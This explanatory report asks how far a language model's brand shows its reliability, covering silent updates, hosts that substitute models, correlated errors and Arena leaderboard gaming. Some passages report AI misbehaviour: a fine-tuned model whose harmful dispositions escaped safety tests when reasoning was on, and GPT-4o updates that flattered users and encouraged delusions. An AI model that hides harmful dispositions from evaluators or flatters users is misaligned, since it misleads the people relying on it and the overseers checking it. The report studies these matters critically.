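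Reasoning effort can affect safety as well as accuracy. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to safety questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. But with reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer that turns reasoning down to save money could expose behaviour that its safety tests missed.

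### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot identifier, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07", should refer to one fixed version of a model. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point at new versions. The model behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" changed across ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A company that built a product on that name at the start would have ended up with a much later model without changing its own code.

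Aliases are convenient because customers get improvements without doing anything. A customer who pins a snapshot, meaning she keeps using it until she decides to switch, can rely on her old tests for longer. But she also keeps the old model's faults, and the developer will eventually retire it.

### What outsiders can check

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on how well an outsider could follow changes to their models. They used public documents and ordinary access to each developer's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on matters such as version names, release notes and whether safety tests refer to a particular version. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%.

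| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Exposes versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1, in part |
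| Lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

Most developers publish safety results, but outsiders cannot confirm which running system the results describe. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without saying which dated snapshot produced them. Anthropic came closest to identifying the system when it said that it had run its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions.

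The study assessed its seven hosts on four separate criteria. Six hosts met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. Hosts can run the same open model differently, but only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision it used for each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that it is identical to the one they tested. Better disclosure is therefore technically possible, at least for hosts.

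The developers' scores did not closely match how well known they were. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points. Cohere got 63% of the points that applied to it, slightly more than OpenAI's 62%. But Cohere's terms of use forbid benchmarking, and five other developers have terms that could discourage it. A developer can therefore publish a lot and still make it hard for outsiders to test its models.

One person scored all the developers. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the developers independently, so we can't tell from the study how often two raters would have agreed. The scores also measure only public disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer changes its models in secret or tests them carelessly.

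The tenant is worse off than a company that uses the API, because none of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot ran. Test results for the API may not apply to the app either. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran long conversations in which a simulated user drifted towards delusions and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app. It suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. OpenAI's documentation presents that API version as a way to evaluate the model in the app.

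### How much do systems really change?

The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li still cite this drop as evidence of drift in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

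The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test counted that as a failure even if the code itself was correct. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the result didn't show that it had become worse at programming. (A company whose software ran the output directly would still have had a serious problem.)

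A model's answers also vary without any update. Kaplan points out that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A change in five answers out of 100 from one week to the next could therefore easily be chance. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They think this suggests an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely.

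Kirgis and colleagues tested the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August tests that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, as graded by another AI model. In October, helpful behaviour was much more common than harmful behaviour. The same comparison for GPT-4o found little change, so a difference in how the two sets of tests were run probably doesn't explain the reversal.

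But OpenAI says that "gpt-5-chat-latest" is an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise to keep the model fixed. It does show that a test result can be badly out of date within two months. The model had improved, so someone who relied on the August result would have trusted the model too little.

A change to a dated snapshot would be more troubling. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to judge another model's answers and measured how far habits the other model picked up on one kind of task carried over to another kind of task. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model.

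That inference rests on weak evidence. Both sets of runs went through a third-party service, which could have changed something. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on June 27, the effect returned, at 0.99. The eight readings of exactly zero could also have come from a technical fault, and Liu discarded another GPT-4o result of zero as a data artefact.

The most recent study is closer to the tenant's situation because it used ordinary chat apps. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to rate the long-term effects of 40 American presidential actions from −5 to +5. They also rated 15 imaginary reforms. Three changes stood out:

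- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 said that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. Its comments were 16% longer on those days, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.
- Mistral's chatbot became much less confident on September 27, when its average confidence in its ratings of the presidential actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. Mistral's release notes described a move to a new interface, but its documentation didn't state which model now gave the answers.
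- On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings. This stopped on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev found no documented cause.

A chatbot's name still gave some information about its answers, though. Gemini's and Claude's ratings of the presidential actions typically differed by 0.5 to 0.6 points from their own ratings 25 days earlier. Two different models on the same day usually differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so switching chatbots changed the ratings more than waiting 25 days. Mistral was the exception, as its ratings changed by about 1 point over that period. The questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether any of these changes made a chatbot more accurate.

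### Three lapses that developers explained afterwards

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

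OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version.

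If a developer's reputation depends partly on how much users enjoy its model, an update that makes the model less honest can improve that reputation, at least for a while.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not".

Anthropic's lapse later that year came from faults in the way it ran its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a misconfiguration that corrupted some output, and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs' effects varied between them, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

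The first fault began on August 5, but Anthropic did not describe it publicly until September 9. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), credits users with helping to find the bugs. Anthropic published a full technical account eight days later. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the detail but also wrote, in *Anthropic*, that the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken "a notable hit".

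Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but it had a similar problem in March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse. One was the 100-word limit. Another lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. The third introduced a bug that made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic says its own use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, so users again noticed them before the company could confirm them.

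The API was unaffected, so two people could have given opposite reports of the same Claude model in the same week, one after using Claude Code and the other after using the API, and both could have been right.

### An average over past versions

Reputation can lag behind a model, making it seem worse or better than it is. Suppose a laboratory's last five versions translated 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86 clauses in 100 correctly, and its reputation reflects the average, 78. The tenant would underestimate the current version by 8 points. If the next update then cut accuracy to 70, she would get 16 fewer correct clauses in 100, but the average would fall only to about 77. She could give recent versions more weight only if she knew when the versions changed.

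Each update also makes old evidence a little less relevant. If each update has a 5% chance of noticeably changing how well a model translates leases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten updates has done so. The 5% is an illustration, and the true figure surely depends on the task and the developer.

Most updates are presumably meant to improve the model, and many do. Someone who had frozen the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have kept its tendency to encourage delusions. But an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse for some users. Chishti and colleagues describe "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An update that corrects the model's errors on ten lease clauses in 100 but introduces errors on five others is an improvement overall, but not for a tenant whose notice period is in one of those five.

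### A reputation for announcing changes

A developer's record of announcing changes helps customers judge how long they can rely on old evidence. If a firm can count on a developer to announce every change, and the developer announces six in a year, the firm can run its 50 files through the model six times and otherwise rely on its last result. If it can't count on the developer, it might test every week and still miss a fault like Claude Code's word limit, which lasted only four days.

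Dated notices also make it easier to trace a decline to a particular change, so a developer that publishes them is more likely to be caught if it cuts corners. A careless developer would therefore find a long record of them hard to copy.

An explanation that follows weeks of complaints is weaker evidence than a notice published before anyone complains. By that standard, Anthropic's record in spring 2026 is mixed. When it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, it told users and explained why, but it explained the word limit only after removing it. Users can check OpenAI's 2025 promise by seeing whether each later change to ChatGPT that outsiders detect has a matching announcement.

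As with reported incidents, a simple count of announced changes would be misleading, because a developer that announces more changes may just make more of them. A better measure would be the share of independently detected changes that the developer had already announced. Studies like Vasilyev's could supply the detected changes, although one month and three changes are far too little data to rank developers.

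## What does the name tell you when products share a model?

Even without updates, the name on an assistant might not be that of the company that trained its model. The owner of the tenant's app may have adapted a second company's model and be paying a third to run it. All three can affect the quality of her translation, but she may know the reputation of only one.

### From the trained model to the app

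A company can make its own model using an existing one. It can fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A host then runs the resulting model, and someone puts a brand on it.

Three companies were behind Composer 2, a model that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched under its own brand in March 2026. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, but didn't disclose this at launch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the host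 Fireworks AI.

Cursor trained Kimi further to make Composer 2. One of Cursor's vice-presidents said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi, and The Decoder reported that the extra training changed the benchmark results. Moonshot's record is therefore some evidence about Composer 2, but a buyer would also need to know how good Cursor is at training models.

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, changed its base model much less. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) explain in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* that the company fine-tuned GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Writer kept the model's architecture and trained the model on a fairly small set of machine-written examples of office and research tasks, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Palmyra x6 therefore probably reflects Z.ai's work more than Composer 2 reflects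 Moonshot's.

Apple describes the five models behind its new Siri as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), an Apple vice-president said that the company had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's Gemini models, a technique called distillation. Another executive said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. So Siri isn't a renamed Gemini, but it may have inherited some of Gemini's behavior, including its mistakes.

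Finally, one model can have many hosts. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 endpoints (separate places to buy it) through the marketplace OpenRouter. The model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 endpoints, on 38% of calls at one, and never at the other three. Prices for a single model differed by as much as thirtyfold between hosts.

### Underrated and overrated brands

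Suppose the famous laboratory's app and the unknown firm's app both run the same model, which translates 80 of every 100 clauses correctly. If the tenant expects 90 correct clauses from the famous laboratory's app and 60 from the unknown firm's, she overrates the first by 10 clauses and underrates the second by 20. She may also pay more for the first app without getting a more accurate translation.

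Buyers could easily underrate Cursor and Writer because neither is among the best-known developers. Composer 2.5, which Cursor also built from Kimi's weights, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Writer's Palmyra x6 averaged higher than five widely used frontier models on six tests of agent work, although Writer ran those tests itself.

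The opposite error is to trust a brand because of work that someone else did, or that was better before the brand's owner changed it. Outside help isn't a bad sign in itself. Apple's own graders preferred its new server model on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 version on 8.7%. Apple also made several other changes, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from Google. But crediting all of it to Apple would be a mistake, because the next Siri might not have the same help.

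A trusted company can also weaken a good model to save money, for instance by compressing it or reusing its answer to a similar earlier question. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text alone, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026). Retrieval can also cause errors. Even an excellent model will give the tenant the wrong notice period if the app supplies it with an outdated version of Finnish tenancy law.

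Such changes aren't always harmful. Apple says it compressed its models substantially and kept their accuracy high, and a longer system prompt may well improve the answers. But buyers usually can't see the changes. Parikh found that a one-line question used 1,247 input tokens (the chunks of text that models read and companies bill for) with Grok 4.7, but only 12 with GPT-4o. Someone was adding over a thousand tokens of text before every message, and Parikh couldn't see what it contained or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

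### Testing what a host really runs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way for a customer to check a host without its cooperation. The customer needs the reference weights, the version of the model that its developer published. She sends about 25 prompts to both the host and the reference model, and collects around ten answers to each prompt from both. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a single mismatch proves nothing. She therefore tests whether the host's answers differ from the reference answers more than the answers within each set differ from one another.

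To measure this, the test counts how many positions in two answers hold the same character or token, and combines the averages:

distance = similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the host match in 12 positions, two reference answers also match in 12, and a host answer matches a reference answer in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the host ran the reference model unchanged, the distance would be close to zero. To see whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, the tester compares batches of reference answers with each other many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6.

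In simulations, the test caught changes such as compression with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 endpoints run by nine hosts selling four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They passed an endpoint if its answers matched either the full-precision weights or a common, slightly rounded version. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed.

Perplexity, a well-known AI search company, failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a different model isn't necessarily a worse one, and the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming problems. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed, but did this work at Stanford and didn't share it with the company before publication.)

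The test can't show a customer what the host changed. Parikh cites later work in which the test rejected the genuine model 67% of the time when somebody had added a prompt. Parikh's method, from October 2026, tries to identify the model instead, using requests for one-word answers such as "Name a smell". Most models give similar answers, but each has a few unusual ones that it gives often, such as "petrichor" where the others say "lavender". With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

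Parikh used all 96 questions to check 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers pointed to Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 as a match. Two times out of three, the model gave its name as Gemma 4. The endpoint also billed the same number of tokens as Gemma 4 for each message. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. By October 20, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter.

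This could have affected people who had never heard of that host. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose where to send ten requests for Maverick, four came back with the Gemma endpoint's token counts. A user disappointed by those answers would probably have blamed Meta.

Of the remaining three mismatches, one was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh couldn't resolve the other two. One was on Mistral's own service, so buying directly from the developer doesn't remove all doubt. There, an older model's answers looked more like those of a newer Mistral release in two runs out of three. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name, or adding text to the prompt.

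The two studies tested for different things, so Parikh's 4 mismatches in 96 can't be compared directly with the other study's 11 in 31. A host can compress a model or add a prompt and still pass Parikh's check, as long as no other model on the list is a closer match. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed.

Unofficial resellers seem to be much riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 endpoints tested from three popular resellers, 11 didn't match the advertised model. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers may have swapped the model, or faults in their service may have lowered the score, but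 in either case a doctor using one of these services would have been wrong to rely on Google's name.

Substitution is getting easier to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) can detect a host that swaps the model on only one request in ten, using a few hundred requests. It also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints tested. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official service by asking questions near the edge of what the model knows. It caught all 155 swaps that would have been profitable and rejected none of the 16 genuine models.

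Closed models are harder to check when the developer sells them directly. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that outsiders don't have the weights, so they can only compare the service with its own past answers. A provider could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the promised model, but customers can't force it to. One such method takes up to 15 minutes per proof, even for models far smaller than the leading ones.

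### False second opinions

If the tenant doubts her translation, she might put the same clause into a second assistant. Suppose she asks both whether she can leave with one month's notice, and that each gets 10% of such yes-or-no questions wrong. How much she learns when they agree depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Over 1,000 questions:

| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 | Same model, same errors |
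|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 94% | 90% |

If the two apps' errors are unrelated, they agree on 820 questions and are right on 810 of those, or 98.8%. If both apps run the same model and it errs in the same way each time, the second answer adds nothing. The tenant is as likely to be wrong as she was after the first answer, but she probably feels more confident. She also loses the warning that a disagreement would have given her.

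Apps that run different models can still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. If two models both get such a question wrong and choose at random among the wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time. In fact they did so about 60% of the time. Among 349 open-weight models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. (These percentages aren't the correlations in the table above, because they leave out how often two models are wrong about the same question.)

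Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the first set and 6.6 in the second, so choosing a different company helps a little. But accuracy mattered more in the first set. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often when both were wrong. The best models from two famous laboratories make fewer mistakes than weaker models, but when both are wrong, they are especially likely to be wrong in the same way.

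The most striking pair, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Google's Text Unicorn, came from different companies. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions (roughly 3,100), and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Parikh later found that Palmyra X5, whose base Writer hasn't named, answers very much like Alibaba's Qwen3. Neither resemblance proves where a Palmyra model came from. But since Palmyra x6 comes from Z.ai's model, a buyer has little reason to assume that one Palmyra model will behave like the last, or that it will provide an independent check on another company's model.

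The tenant could instead ask the second assistant to mark the first one's translation, but this has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Some graders overrated models from their own company even more.

Models also share errors when they write freely instead of choosing from a list. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (June 2026), Zheng, Guan and Liu gave programming tasks in the language Rust to six models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Rust programmers download packages of ready-made code, and about 22% of the packages the models referred to didn't exist.

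Some of these names belonged to real modules, which are parts of a package, but the models had mistaken them for whole packages. More than one model made the same mistake with 55% of the module names, compared with only 25% of the other invented names. Zheng and colleagues suggest that gaps in the training data may lead different models to the same confusion. The percentages count a name even if the models produced it on different tasks, so they don't show how often two models would make the same mistake on the same task. The models are also about a year old.

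The pattern still matters to the tenant. Two assistants are unlikely to invent the same notice period, but both might read an unusual clause as the standard one. She would also find this kind of mistake the hardest to spot, because the wrong answer looks normal.

Different names therefore don't guarantee independent evidence. If two assistants agree about the tenant's notice period, she can't tell from their brands whether the chance they are right is closer to 98.8% or 90%. A Finnish-speaking friend could also misread the clause, but probably for different reasons than a language model would.

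## Where does a reputation come from, and do people weigh it well?

The tenant chose the famous laboratory's assistant because she had heard it was good. Perhaps she saw it near the top of a ranking, read about its launch, or has a sister who uses it at work. Some of these sources follow reliability much more closely than others:

| Source of reputation | Does it track reliability? |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards | Partly. They compare models directly, but reward whatever their voters or tests reward |
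| Launch claims | Weakly, because the developer chooses the tests and sometimes the version |
| Press coverage | Weakly, because it often repeats launch claims and depends on which failures become public |
| Market share | Weakly, because price and default settings also bring in users |
| Older products | Partly, if the same people and methods produced the new one |
| Personal use | Well for answers the user can check, poorly for the rest |

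These are rough judgements. Good measurements seem to be missing for press coverage and market share in particular.

### How Arena ranks models

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website that ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or against both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters therefore can't simply favour a famous developer, so a good Arena score can add to a developer's reputation rather than just reflect it.

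The scores come from a formula for the chance that one model beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If there are no ties, a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes, and one 20 points ahead should win 53%. Two models can be many places apart on the leaderboard and still be almost equally popular.

Popularity is also different from accuracy. A voter who can't read Finnish would probably choose the more fluent of two translations of a Finnish lease, even if it got the notice period wrong.

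### Publishing the best of many tries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers had tested many unreleased versions on Arena and published only the scores they wanted. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 such versions and Google tested ten. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard.

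A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a laboratory submits 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, an advantage that a rival submitting only one version doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

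LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its highest score is taking advantage of this kind of error. LMArena argued more convincingly that new votes keep arriving after a launch, so a lucky score drifts back towards the model's real level. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to roughly 52%.

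The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave much larger boosts, although their paper is inconsistent about the size. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. The boost depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. LMArena's figure implies that scores typically vary by about 5 points, while a 50-point boost from 20 versions implies about 27. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the boost from 27 versions at 32 to 56 points in a sample of 4,676 contests, though the boost would shrink with more votes.

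Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in quality. If so, a developer that finds which of 27 versions users like best has improved its product, as LMArena points out. But users benefit only if the developer releases that version.

Developers can also learn what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

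Neither side is neutral. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. But the version people could download was a different one. Its later ranking appears in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025):

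| Version of Maverick | Place on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental, standard ranking | 2nd |
| Experimental, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers | 5th |
| Released | 32nd |

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

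Meta had put the word "experimental" in the model's name, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta didn't say that the score didn't apply to the free model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported.

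The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. The gaps between scores were often tiny, and Maverick was ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's overall index. It did much worse on long documents, although Meta had advertised that it could handle a million tokens. In a test of stories about 120,000 tokens long, it got 28.1% of the questions right, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer with very long contracts to analyse would have learned little about this weakness from either Arena ranking.

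The misleading score also spread to news coverage. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* reported in its headline that the new models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on LMArena, and its opening summary gave Maverick's score as 1,417 without mentioning the experimental version. Someone who saw the leaderboard, Meta's announcement and this article might have counted them as three independent sources, but all three relied on the same votes for a model that nobody could download.

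### What Arena has changed

A developer can still get a score on launch day, but it must first confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the site will remove a model if the two differ. If Arena collected votes before the release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Since July 2025, Arena has kept a public log of changes to its scoring methods.

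What Meta did with Maverick would therefore break the rules today. But developers can still test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Without those changes, a developer can still launch whichever version scored highest, even if it did so by luck. New votes should gradually remove the effect of luck, but they won't correct for voters who prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one.

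Arena has also started to measure something closer to reliability. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, one of its newer scores tracks how often a model's commands fail when it operates a computer, and failures count against the model regardless of how well it writes.

### Defaults, old products and personal experience

A developer can gain a large market share by putting its model in apps people already use. In April 2026, Fortune reported that Meta planned to add its new model, Muse Spark, to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger within weeks. Many of those users would never have compared it with another model. Market share is better evidence of reliability when customers have tried several assistants on work they can check and keep paying for one.

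Meta also shows the problem with judging a developer by its older products. According to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "sidelined the entire Gen AI organization" after Llama 4. LeCun was leaving and had quarrelled with the company, but if he is right, Llama 4's record is weak evidence about Muse Spark, whether a buyer remembers the second place or the scandal.

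Personal experience has the advantage that marketing departments don't choose the tasks on which people judge the system. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others. Good experiences may have built that trust, but people who already trust a tool also use it more.

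What a user learns about a system depends on whether she can see its mistakes. One student trusted ChatGPT to fix faulty code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another became more cautious only after he looked up references it had given him and found that they didn't exist.

### What people do with a famous name

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested how a description of an AI model affects what people do with its output (*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*).

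In one study, 42 students from computer science courses did a practice job interview. Some days later, they rated several of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety. They then read a description of an AI system and saw ratings and advice they believed came from it. In fact, trained researchers had marked every interview using the same method.

Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta AI had built an advanced one, trained on 63 million news articles and fine-tuned on interviews. A quiz made sure they had taken in the details.

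| What the researchers compared | Effect size (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How closely students' ratings matched the system's | 0.42 | 0.007 |
| How much students moved their earlier ratings towards the system's | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Agreement with the written advice | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| Willingness to apply the advice | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Willingness to use the system | not significant | 0.061 |
| Self-reported trust | not significant | 0.269 |

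The "Meta" group was more favourable on every measure. For the second row, if we picked one student at random from each group, the "Meta" student would have moved further towards the system about three times in four. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the description had no effect. With six comparisons, the results for written advice and willingness to apply it could plausibly be luck, but the first two results are stronger.

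The students followed the Meta system more but didn't report significantly more trust in it. Perhaps they didn't realise how much the description had influenced them. But the Meta group's trust was slightly higher, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The study also can't isolate the effect of Meta's name, because the two descriptions differed in the algorithm, the training data and an explicit label of "Basic" or "Advanced", as well as the developer. Students might have reacted just as strongly to an advanced model from a company they had never heard of.

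In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate the same chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but introduced it as the product of either a new American company or a new Chinese one. Before the debate, participants had less trust in the "Chinese" model's human-like qualities, such as its integrity and good intentions, but about the same trust in how well it would function. Both versions changed participants' minds to a similar extent.

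Liu and colleagues found an effect on one kind of reported trust but not on behaviour, almost the reverse of what Chu and colleagues found. A researcher who measured only one could easily misjudge how much a label matters. But both companies in the debate study were invented and had no track record, so the study tested the effect of a country's name more than that of a developer's reputation.

Experts use reputation too. In *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues, 2017), professional programmers judged code they hadn't written. Their assessments depended on both the reputation of the code's source and how readable the code was. A second study, run online, largely repeated the result. The programmers could read the code themselves, but using its source as a cue may still have been sensible, since even a skilled reader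 can miss a bug.

### After the first mistakes

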